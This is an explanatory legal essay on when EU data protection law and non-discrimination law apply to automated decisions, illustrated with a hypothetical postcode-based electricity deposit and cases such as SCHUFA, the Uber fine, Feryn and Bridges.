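# Data protection law and non-discrimination law in automated decisions: when each applies and whom each protects

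## The two bodies of law and the making of an automated decision

Two bodies of European law govern decisions that companies and public authorities make about people with the help of computers. Data protection law sets conditions for using information about people. Non-discrimination law forbids treating people worse because of certain characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin. According to *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), the overlap between the two was for a long time the main legal basis on which Europeans could fight discrimination by algorithms. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation of states, adopted a Framework Convention on AI. Both are meant partly to protect existing fundamental rights, so the older laws remain the place to start.

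An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes outright or that relies heavily on the system's output. Some of these systems are quite simple and follow rules that staff have typed in. Others use machine learning, which finds correlations in past records and uses them to make predictions. Welfare agencies in several European countries use one kind or the other to predict fraud, and employment agencies use them to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work. According to Xenidis, the simpler systems seem to be more widespread in public administration, while the learning systems that agencies build themselves may still be experiments.

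A person may still make the final decision after seeing a computer's recommendation. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, argues that many of the risks of discrimination stay the same in such cases, since people tend to follow the recommendation, either because it seems rational or because following it reduces their own responsibility. The law sometimes treats fully automated decisions differently from those involving a person. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, a much narrower set than automated decisions in general.

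### From payment records to a deposit

Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody, for instance to predict whether she will pay her bills. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) divide it into three stages, following a Council of Europe recommendation of 2010. An organisation collects data, analyses them automatically to find correlations, and then applies a correlation to an individual. The guidelines come from the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body that brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until 2018. Most of the automated decisions that worry lawyers go through all three stages, but some do not. For example, a fine that follows automatically from a speed camera's picture needs no prediction about the driver.

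A hypothetical electricity company from *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) illustrates the stages. The company singles out people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. Using the postcode alone would illustrate the same point more simply.

The first stage consists of the company's own records of each customer's name, address, bills and payment dates. These records are ordinary, since a company that sells electricity on credit could hardly do without them.

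At the second stage, the company's software searches five years of these records for whatever distinguishes the customers who did not pay. It finds a postcode where 5% of customers ran into serious payment trouble and then became unreachable, leaving an average debt of 1,000 euros that the company had to write off. The company wrote off nothing for its other customers. The resulting predictive model has a single rule, which is that a customer in this postcode has a 5% chance of disappearing with an unpaid debt.

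The third stage begins when a new customer, whom Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call Alice, applies for a contract. The system reads her address, and because she lives in the postcode, the company requires a deposit of 1,000 euros. Someone who applies on the same day from the next postcode pays 100. Alice has never missed a payment, like 95% of the people in her area, but the model cannot distinguish her from the 5% who do not pay. Even if the prediction is entirely accurate for the postcode as a whole, Alice must deposit 900 euros more than her neighbour. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that some real electricity companies have a deposit policy of this kind.

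People make choices at each of these stages, and those choices can introduce bias. Xenidis points to skewed data collection, historical records that carry old prejudices forward, and developers' decisions about what to predict and from which characteristics. Suppose the electricity company had for years offered payment plans to customers in arrears in one district but not in another. Its records would show more unpaid debts in the second district, and the software would treat the result of the company's own past conduct as a fact about the people who live there.

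In the 1980s an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School wrote a program to help select students by reproducing the decisions that the school's human selectors had made in earlier years. To match those decisions, he gave negative weightings to women and to applicants who were not white. The Commission for Racial Equality, then the responsible British watchdog, concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. Anyone who read the program could find the weightings. The electricity company's model contains no entry for ethnic origin or sex, only a postcode, and much of the legal difficulty in automated decisions comes from that difference.

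### The instruments and whom they bind

The central data protection law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. As a regulation, it takes effect directly in every member state without the need for a national law. It binds both companies and public authorities. It covers organisations with an establishment in the Union, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Its exceptions, none of which applies to an electricity company, are purely private and household activities, matters outside EU law such as national security, and the work of police and prosecutors, which a separate directive covers.

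EU law spreads its non-discrimination rules over several directives rather than a single text, and four of them matter most. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Racial Equality Directive, covers racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection and the supply of goods and services. The Employment Equality Directive of the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Two more directives cover sex, one from 2004 for goods and services and one from 2006 for employment.

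A directive binds a company through the national law that implements it. Article 19 of the Racial Equality Directive addresses it to the member states, which had until July 2003 to write its rules into their own law. Alice would therefore sue under the equal treatment legislation of her own country. If the meaning of the directive were in doubt, the national court could ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret it. Member states may also protect people better than the directive requires, which is one reason why the same deposit can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

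Of the four directives, only those on ethnic origin and on sex in goods and services are relevant to the electricity contract in the example. If the company asked all customers over seventy for a higher deposit, it would therefore breach none of the four, though national law might prohibit it.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2016), binding since 2009, ranks above the regulation and the directives. Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data. It requires fair processing for specified purposes, on the basis of consent or another basis in law, and supervision by an independent authority. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it then names, so its list is open, unlike those in the directives. But Article 51 addresses the Charter to the EU's own institutions, and to the member states "only when they are implementing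 Union law". It does not mention private companies, such as an electricity company. On that wording, the Charter matters to Alice mainly through legislation such as the GDPR, whose first recital invokes Article 8.

The European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty from 1950, binds states. So Alice cannot take the electricity company to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that she can complain there that her state did not protect her sufficiently against the company. The Convention has no article on personal data, but the Strasbourg court has derived data protection principles from the right to private life.

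The Convention does have an article on discrimination, Article 14, with an open list of grounds ending in "or other status". But the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) stresses that the article does not prohibit discrimination as such, only discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. Alice would have to connect her deposit to one of those, perhaps respect for her home. She would not have to prove a violation of that right, but her complaint would have to come within its reach, and it is far from obvious that a complaint about an electricity deposit would.

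Protocol 12 to the Convention removes this limit for the states that have accepted it, by extending the ban to the enjoyment of any right the law lays down. Many states have not accepted it. *Protocol No. 12 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, lists 20 states as parties, including ten EU members, among them the Netherlands and Spain. Germany, Italy and Belgium signed the protocol but never ratified it, and France and Sweden do not appear in the entry.

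### The basic terms, applied to the deposit

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, so the regulation does not protect companies. It protects people whatever their nationality or place of residence, but it does not apply to the dead. Alice's name, address and payment history are all personal data. The Article 29 Working Party treats inferences about an individual as new personal data, so the risk that the company attaches to Alice's name is also personal data, even though she never supplied it.

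Processing covers almost anything done with such data, from collection to erasure. The electricity company processes data each time it stores Alice's address, looks it up or runs it through the model.

The controller is the person or body that determines the purposes and means of the processing. Here that is the electricity company, since it decided to use customers' records to predict unpaid debts. If it hires a software firm to run the model on its behalf, the firm becomes a "processor" with its own duties, and the electricity company remains the controller. A controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, for example that the person has consented or that the processing is necessary for a contract with her. It must also follow principles such as fairness, accuracy and a limit on the amount of data, and be able to demonstrate that it does.

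Non-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, called protected grounds. These include ethnic origin but not postcode. Differentiation is a neutral word for treating people differently, such as charging one customer 1,000 euros and another 100. Most differentiation in commercial life is legal.

Under Article 2 of the Racial Equality Directive, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person worse than somebody else in a similar position because of racial or ethnic origin. The electricity company would discriminate directly if it asked Alice for the higher deposit because of her ethnic origin.

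The same article covers indirect discrimination, in which an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The postcode rule may qualify if most people in the postcode belong to an ethnic minority. The company may still defend itself by showing an objective justification, which requires a legitimate aim and a measure that is appropriate and necessary to achieve it. Avoiding bad debts looks like a legitimate aim, but it is much less clear whether a deposit of 1,000 euros from everyone in the area is necessary for it. Proving that it meant no harm does not help the company, since Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that indirect discrimination depends on the effect of a practice, regardless of intention.

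A proxy is a neutral-looking characteristic that correlates with a protected ground. In the example, the postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin if it allows a good guess at a customer's origin. A company can deliberately use the postcode to hide discrimination, which scholars call masking. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that accidental discrimination is probably more common. The electricity company in their example does not know who lives in the area where it charges more, and the residents may never find out that others pay less.

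### Two questions about Alice's deposit

Suppose that Alice does find out and wants to object. How far each law helps her depends first on when it begins to apply. The company built its model from other people's records before she arrived. The Article 29 Working Party holds that a controller must meet the GDPR's requirements at all three stages of profiling. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that the model produced at the middle stage, such as the statement that 80% of the people in a certain postcode pay their bills late, is not personal data because it refers to no individual, although data protection law does apply when somebody uses the model on a person. The two positions are compatible, because a model can be built from personal data without being personal data itself, but they leave some doubt about what Alice could demand in respect of the model. Non-discrimination law defines discrimination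 in terms of treatment and disadvantage, and it is hard to see either while the company is only gathering records and calculating.

Alice's claim under the Racial Equality Directive depends on the ethnic origins of the people who must pay the high deposit. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give two versions of her story. In the first, most of these people have a dark skin colour. In the second, they have the same mix of ethnic origins, ages and genders as the whole country. Alice's payment record and her 1,000 euros can be the same in both. The GDPR applies to both in the same way, since the company uses her personal data either way. Under the directive, she has an argument in the first version but none in the second, even if everyone in the postcode is poor and the deposit makes them poorer. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that the second version is far-fetched. In many countries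 people with an immigrant background are on average poorer than others, so a rule that affects poor areas will often affect ethnic minorities as well.

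## Processing: the point at which data protection law applies

Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing as "any operation or set of operations which is performed on personal data", with or without a computer. Under Article 2, the GDPR covers information on paper only if it belongs, or is meant to belong, to a filing system. So the GDPR began to apply to the electricity company's database when the company stored the first customer's address, perhaps years before it considered asking anyone for a higher deposit.

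The definition does not mention harm, and most of the duties that come with it do not depend on harm either. A company that keeps payment records for longer than it needs them breaches Article 5 even if nobody ever looks at them. In *Google Spain* (2014), a case under the directive that preceded the GDPR, a man wanted Google to remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts. The Court of Justice held that his right did not depend on the links having harmed him. A breach also does not require one person to be worse off than another. If the electricity company kept every customer's records for too long, it would breach the regulation towards all of them, even though it treated them equally.

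Compensation does require harm. The Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic characteristics, and one man was offended to learn which party it had linked him to. In *Österreichische Post* (2023) the Court held that a breach alone gives no right to compensation, although the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness. A data protection authority can impose a fine without proving damage, although damage is one factor in setting the amount. It must show that the controller acted intentionally or negligently, as the Court held the same year in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a case about a German property company accused of storing tenants' data for too long.

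### What binds the company at each stage

When the electricity company signs up a customer, it can rely on the contract as its legal basis for recording her name, address and payments, because it could not bill her without them. It must specify its purposes at this point and, under Article 13, tell her those purposes, the legal basis, the storage period and her rights. The principle of data minimisation limits it to the data necessary for those purposes. If the application form also asked for her place of birth, the company would probably breach that principle as soon as she filled it in, even if it never used the answer.

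Searching five years of records for patterns among the non-payers is a new use of the data. The company can supply electricity without a predictive model, so the contract is a doubtful legal basis for building one. The company would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding bad debts, which Article 6 allows unless the interests or rights of the people whose data it uses override that interest.

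The company must also respect purpose limitation, the principle that a controller may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context of the collection and the possible consequences for the people concerned. Statistical purposes count as compatible, subject to safeguards. But recital 162 limits this to statistics that are not used for decisions about particular individuals, and the company wants its statistic to set deposits. Even if the new use is compatible, the company must inform its customers before it starts.

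The principle of accuracy applies here too. If the records show a bill as unpaid when the customer has paid it, the company must correct the entry. A few such errors could change the result for a small postcode.

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people's rights and freedoms. In this written assessment, the controller sets out the planned processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are and how it will deal with them. An assessment is always required if the controller uses systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people as the basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The provision does not contain the word "solely", so the duty applies even if an employee will take the final decision. Recital 75 lists discrimination among the risks that processing can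 create. The company may therefore have to consider, before anybody has paid a deposit, whether its postcode rule would disadvantage an ethnic minority. A claim under the Racial Equality Directive would normally arise later.

Alice's own data enter the system when she applies. The company has to inform her, have a legal basis for assessing her risk, and keep its records about her accurate. The accuracy requirement is of limited help to her. She does live in the postcode, and 5% of the customers there did leave debts, so she cannot point to a false entry. If the company relies on its legitimate interest, she can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her own situation, such as her clean payment record. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests.

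### Article 22 and the credit score

In principle, Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person concerned, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

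If the computer sets Alice's deposit and no employee looks at her case, the decision is solely automated. It is less certain that the 1,000 euro deposit affects her significantly. The Article 29 Working Party thought that a price difference could qualify if prohibitively high prices effectively bar someone from a service. A large electricity deposit could do that to a household without savings, but would only inconvenience a wealthy applicant in the same postcode. So Article 22 might protect one resident and not the other, although the company applied the same rule to both. The company could reply that it needs automation to conclude contracts, but this is hard to believe if an employee could check a payment history in a few minutes.

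A company can also avoid Article 22 by having a person review the decision. The Working Party required this review to be more than a token gesture, carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If the review is genuine, Article 22 does not apply, even if the reviewer usually agrees with the computer. In *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a study of decisions by public authorities, Buchheister (2025) considers Article 22 rather insufficient against discrimination, especially because it is limited to solely automated processing.

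In December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders and other businesses. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did, much as the electricity company does with Alice's postcode. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its business customers chose whom to deal with.

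The Court read "decision" broadly, holding that the automated calculation of a score is a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan. The Court also wanted to close a gap, because if only the lender made a decision, Article 22 would not bind SCHUFA, and the lender would have to account for a score that it generally could not explain. (A later section on problems of proof covers the right to an explanation.) The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

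After this judgment, Article 22 can apply to a scoring company even when its score goes to a loan officer who nearly always follows it. It remains unclear how heavily the lender must rely on the score. A bank that treats it as one factor among ten might not "draw strongly" on it, and the bank's own account of its practice will often be the main evidence. Under the judgment, the earliest step that counts as a decision is producing the score, which concerns one identified person. Building the model from other people's records happens before that and is not a decision about anyone.

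### The Uber fine

Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts if it suspected fraud or if their customer ratings were too low, and it closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had breached Article 22, and had also breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. The Board, which succeeded the Working Party, brings together the national data protection authorities.

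The case began when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and it examined incidents between 2018 and 2022. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the breach of Article 22 to the "complete absence of human intervention". The effect on drivers was significant because they could not accept rides or earn money through a blocked account. The same complaints had already led to fines of 10 million euros in 2023 for informing drivers poorly and 290 million euros in 2024 for transferring data outside the Union.

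Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. In the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling describes the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR, after a 1.2 billion euro fine against Meta. Uber told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews. If a court concluded that employees actually reviewed the suspensions in the relevant years, the finding under Article 22 would be hard to uphold, although the finding on information could stand.

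In the published accounts, no part of the breach involves a protected ground. The authority did not have to compare the drivers with anyone, or show that the ratings were biased or the suspicions of fraud unfounded. A driver who had cheated had the same right not to lose his account through an automated decision alone. Under non-discrimination law, the drivers would have needed to make a different case, for example that customers gave lower ratings to drivers of a certain ethnic origin and that Uber's threshold therefore excluded more of those drivers.

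The fine also shows how little Article 22 protects people against bad outcomes. Uber could have had an employee examine each file and then close the same accounts because of the same ratings, without breaching the article. *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling* (Mann and Matzner, 2020) adopts a distinction from Gellert and colleagues that fits this case: data protection law concerns actions, chiefly processing, whereas anti-discrimination law concerns an outcome, whatever actions led to it.

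### Data that identify nobody

Data protection law applies from the first record onwards, but it covers only personal data, and some of the information that shapes an automated decision identifies nobody. Recital 26 of the GDPR excludes anonymous information. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The statement that 5% of the customers in a postcode left unpaid debts is anonymous if thousands of customers live there. If only twenty did, the 5% would be a single customer, whom the neighbours might well be able to identify.

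Removing names often does not take data outside data protection law. A company that replaces names with codes and keeps the key has pseudonymised the data, which remain personal data for that company. Whether they are also personal data for a recipient without the key was long disputed. The Court of Justice addressed this question in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments, with codes in place of names, to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the names. Several people complained that the agency had never told them it would share data with Deloitte.

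The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. The Court held that a comment expressing someone's opinion relates to that person. It also held that coded data can be personal for the body that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The agency therefore had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

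Suppose the electricity company passed coded payment records to a firm that builds payment models for its own purposes. If the firm could not identify the customers, the GDPR might not apply to its use of those records. The electricity company would still need a legal basis for sharing them and would have to tell its customers about the firm.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, data would not necessarily have been personal under the new text even if they could be used to identify an individual. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". From February 2026 the member states opposed the change, and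 the negotiating position they agreed in the Council on 21 October keeps the existing definition.

The 2016 definition applies for now, but the boundary may still move. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes the definition as unchanged only on the face of it, because the Council also wants new pseudonymisation rules that would make it easier to train AI. In September, Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, summarised an earlier compromise text under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual. That is close to what the Court had already decided, so such a rule would probably change less than the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only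 then.

The Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council's first draft, from early 2026, appears to have dropped this change as well, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### Trained models and the people they are used on

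Zuiderveen Borgesius's view that a trained model referring to no individual is not personal data works well for a single rule about a postcode, but less well for large models, some of which can reproduce parts of their training data. The European Data Protection Board addressed such models in Opinion 28/2024, requested by the Irish authority, and took the view that authorities must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, or obtain it through queries, by means reasonably likely to be used.

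The electricity company's model passes this test easily, because nobody could reconstruct a customer's payment history from one percentage. The Board considered a developer that uses personal data unlawfully to build a model and then makes the model anonymous. In its view, the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation as long as no new personal data came in. If somebody later used the model on new people, the GDPR would apply to that use, but the original breach should not affect whether that use is lawful. Alice could therefore complain about the use of her own address, but probably not on the ground that the company had no right to search the earlier customers' records. An authority could still act against the original breach, and the Board lists deleting the model as one possible measure.

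The Digital Omnibus could also make it easier to justify building a model. According to *AI* (2026), a statement by noyb, the campaign group of the privacy lawyer Max Schrems, the Council's text contains a new Article 88bis under which companies would generally have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". In Rudl's more restrained account, companies would still need a legitimate interest under Article 6, and people would keep their right to object. noyb replies that this right would apply even if the new article did not mention it. On either account, the electricity company would find it easier to pass the balancing test for using its five years of records if its software counted as AI.

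Mann and Matzner argue, more fundamentally, that data protection rights, which focus on individuals, do not protect against the discriminatory potential of profiling. Their reason is that algorithms build group profiles from data about certain people, gathered at a particular time and place, and these profiles are then applied to other people in other contexts. They also cite Wachter and Mittelstadt's observation that companies can avoid many of the restrictions by anonymising data before drawing inferences from it.

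The conclusion is too broad. Anyone who applies a profile to an identified person processes that person's data, so Alice has rights to information and objection, and possibly those under Article 22, however the company obtained its 5%. But the criticism is right about the earlier stages. Alice can access and correct her own data, but she has no such rights over the records of the people who moved away without paying. Existing customers have rights over their own records but little reason to use them, since the higher deposit falls on newcomers. The balancing of interests under Article 6 also concerns the people whose data the company uses, and Alice is not yet one of them while the company builds the model. The impact assessment is broader, because Article 35 refers to risks for "natural persons" in general.

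Purtova, whose work Mann and Matzner discuss, concluded in 2018 that all data processing that could affect people should trigger legal protection, whether or not the data are personal. This would close the gap, but it would leave the law with hardly any limits. Rules designed for customer files would also have to govern traffic counts and weather records.

Some decisions affect people without using any personal data about them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. They record more crime there because they are there more often, and the figures then seem to justify sending even more officers. The police need only the number of recorded crimes in each neighbourhood to decide where to patrol. If officers stop a resident and write down her name, they process her personal data, and the separate directive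 for the police applies. But the decision to patrol her neighbourhood used only totals, so she cannot use data protection law to challenge it, even if the police stop people there far more often than in the next neighbourhood.

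## Less favourable treatment: the point at which non-discrimination law applies

The residents of that neighbourhood have a better chance under non-discrimination law, which concerns how the police treat people, whatever information the police used. But their complaint would have to meet that law's conditions, including those on scope. The Racial Equality Directive does not clearly cover policing, so the residents would probably have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

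### The elements of a claim

A discrimination claim needs some treatment or rule, a disadvantage that results from it, a comparison with other people, a protected ground, and an area of life that the law covers. Chopin and Germaine (2026), in *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025*, describe an Irish case in which all five are clear. A woman who had worked for the police for 16 years, with adjustments for her disabilities, applied for promotion to sergeant. Almost all of her roughly 200 eligible colleagues were promoted, but the police told her that they had held up her promotion "because of medical grounds". In 2023 the Workplace Relations Commission, which decides such disputes, found direct discrimination and ordered the police to pay her 50,000 euros.

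She was refused promotion to the higher rank, which was less favourable treatment than her promoted colleagues, the comparators, received. Disability is a protected ground, and the Employment Equality Directive covers promotion. The directive would not have applied if an insurer had refused her a policy because of the same disability.

The comparator can be hypothetical. The Racial Equality Directive also allows a comparison with how somebody else "would be treated" in a similar position. A woman rejected by hiring software can compare herself with a man who never applied. This comparison can be unusually exact with software, because an expert with access to the system could change the sex on her application and run it again, which is impossible with a human manager. The result may still mislead if other entries, such as a women's college, also reveal her sex. According to Chopin and Germaine,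 the French statute does not mention hypothetical comparators, but French courts use them.

The claimant must also link the treatment to a protected ground. Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent. Some national courts do not follow this rule. Chopin and Germaine report Bulgarian judgments that required the unequal treatment to be carried out "knowingly", or that defined indirect discrimination by a hidden discriminatory aim. Such a test would favour a company that uses a machine learning model, since its staff often do not know which characteristics lowered an applicant's score.

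Indirect discrimination depends on how a rule affects one group compared with others, rather than on how an individual is treated. Chopin and Germaine describe a Romanian case in which a local council used a points system to allocate social housing. Applicants gained points if their children attended at least 80% of their classes and lost points if a child had dropped out. An NGO complained to the equality body that these and other criteria mainly affected Roma, who made up about 75% of the people in the town's social housing. In January 2024 the equality body found that the education criteria discriminated indirectly, relying partly on statistics about how many Roma children leave school early. It issued only a warning, and nobody has reported that the council changed its system. The legal analysis would be the same if a computer had applied the points system.

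The last element, the area of life, can exclude a case however bad the treatment was. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, for example, deals mainly with employment and private contracts. According to a motion in the German Bundestag, the act does not fully cover the state's own actions. Constitutional law and the rules on state liability are no equal substitute, according to the motion, because people generally bear the whole burden of proof and must also show fault.

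### Why gathering data and training a model are usually too early

The electricity company records every customer's address and payments in the same way. Neither recording this data nor training the model on it involves refusing anyone a contract or charging anyone more. Training gives the company a statistic about a postcode, which could become the basis for indirect discrimination if most of the people there belong to an ethnic minority. But the company has not yet set a deposit, so there is no disadvantage and nothing to compare.

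Knowing the model is also not enough to tell whether the residents will be worse off. The company could demand 1,000 euros from each of them, but it could also use the same 5% to decide where to offer payment plans or free debt advice. In the second case the residents would be better off than their neighbours, even though the data and the model were the same. A rule prohibiting the model itself would prevent both uses.

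Data protection law can apply earlier because a controller needs a legal basis for using somebody's data, regardless of how it uses other people's data. Non-discrimination law, by contrast, generally lets private companies choose their customers and employees as they like, provided they avoid certain reasons and effects. Early control under data protection law is also useful in practice because someone who has lost a job because of a secret profile may have no way of finding out that the profile exists.

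As early as 2012, some scholars nevertheless argued for putting more weight on the later point. They thought it was becoming too difficult to control in advance all data collection and all the new knowledge that organisations derive from the data. They proposed stricter control over how organisations use that knowledge, a ban on any processing that leads to unfair differences in treatment, and compensation high enough to deter misuse.

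The first part of this argument still holds. Few of the electricity company's customers could have predicted, when they gave their addresses, what a computer would find in five years of payments. But control over use depends on somebody noticing the use, and Alice has no reason to suspect that her neighbour pays less. High compensation would not deter the company much if its customers hardly ever found out. The proposal would also require a definition of an unfair difference, which non-discrimination law has mostly avoided by listing protected grounds. Stronger control over use should therefore supplement the early duties, not replace them.

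A 2013 comparison of the two laws by other scholars emphasises their similarities. Both increasingly work through public bodies, procedures and individual rights. It starts from *Huber* (C-524/06), a 2008 judgment in which the Court of Justice treated keeping data as discrimination. Germany kept a central register of foreigners, including citizens of other EU countries, and used it partly to fight crime. It had no comparable register of Germans. Heinz Huber, an Austrian who lived and worked in Germany, wanted his data deleted.

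The Court held that EU law prohibited such a system for fighting crime, because a state prosecutes crimes regardless of the offender's nationality. The case concerned nationality discrimination, which the Racial Equality Directive does not cover, although the EU treaties protect Union citizens against it. But the reasoning shows when gathering data can itself be less favourable treatment. The electricity company would treat applicants with foreign-sounding names less favourably if it required bank statements only from them. They would be worse off as soon as it asked, even if it later charged everyone the same deposit.

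### Discrimination without an identified victim

*Feryn* (C-54/07), also from 2008, had no individual complainant, unlike *Huber*, which concerned a man whose data were in the register. A director of Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, had said publicly that it could not employ "immigrants" as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued. The first court dismissed the case because nobody had shown that a particular person had applied and been rejected over their origin, and Ireland and the United Kingdom defended that position before the Court of Justice.

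The Court disagreed. It held that a public statement of this kind is itself direct discrimination in recruitment, because it is likely to discourage some people from applying and so hinder their access to the labour market. National law must provide effective sanctions even without an identifiable victim. The statement also created a presumption that Feryn's recruitment policy was discriminatory, which the company could rebut by showing that its actual hiring practice did not match the statement.

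Two later cases concerned sexual orientation. In *Asociația Accept* (C-81/12, 2013), a prominent figure at a Romanian football club ruled out hiring a gay player. The Court held that his remarks could count against the club even though he had no legal power to hire anyone, because the public saw him as having a leading role there. In *Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (C-507/18, 2020), an Italian lawyer said on the radio that he would never want to employ homosexual people in his firm. He was not recruiting or planning to, but an Italian court had ordered him to pay the association 10,000 euros.

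The Court of Justice held that the Employment Equality Directive could still apply, provided the link between the remarks and access to employment was more than hypothetical. National courts must consider whether the speaker has, or seems to have, a decisive influence on hiring, what he said, and whether he said it in public. The Court also accepted that national law may let an association sue without an individual victim, although the directive does not require states to allow this. In a country that does not allow it, the law may prohibit early discrimination while hardly anyone is able to sue over it.

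Non-discrimination law can therefore apply before an employer rejects a real applicant, because a statement can be enough. The phrase "only at the point of differential treatment" is too narrow if it means the moment of rejection. But the statements in these cases could discourage people who read or heard them from applying, whereas a biased model on a company's server cannot discourage anyone who does not know about it. The position would be different if an employer announced on its careers page that its software ranks applicants of a certain origin last.

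The prohibition on instructions to discriminate comes even closer to the design of a system. Under Article 2(4) of the Racial Equality Directive, such an instruction counts as discrimination, and the text does not require that anyone obey it. The German act expressly includes inducing a person to do something that "can" disadvantage an employee on a protected ground. If a manager orders a programmer to subtract points for foreign names, the order is therefore probably discrimination before the programmer writes any code. If the manager programs the weighting himself, it is less clear whether he instructs anyone, since the German provision, for one, refers to influencing another person. In a typical machine learning project the question does not arise, because the manager asks only for a model that predicts good employees, and the bias comes from the records.

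The definition of indirect discrimination also allows early claims, because it covers a rule that "would put" people of a certain ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. A claimant does not have to wait for statistics to show the harm. The idea goes back to *O'Flynn* (C-237/94), a 1996 case about a British payment for funeral costs that was available only if the burial took place in the United Kingdom. The Court of Justice held that it was enough that the condition was liable to affect migrant workers more than British ones, and did not require figures showing that it had.

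If national law allowed such a claim, an association could therefore challenge the electricity company's deposit rule on the day the company adopted it, before it charged anyone a deposit. The association could use census data to show who lives in the postcode. But "would put" still refers to a "provision, criterion or practice", and it is difficult to describe a correlation as any of these if an analyst has found it but nobody has decided to apply it.

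British law goes further for public authorities. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges*, decided in August 2020, the Court of Appeal applied this duty to South Wales Police, which had been trialling live facial recognition in public places. The police had never satisfied themselves, either directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable race or sex bias. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court found this understandable but held that it did not discharge the police's own duty.

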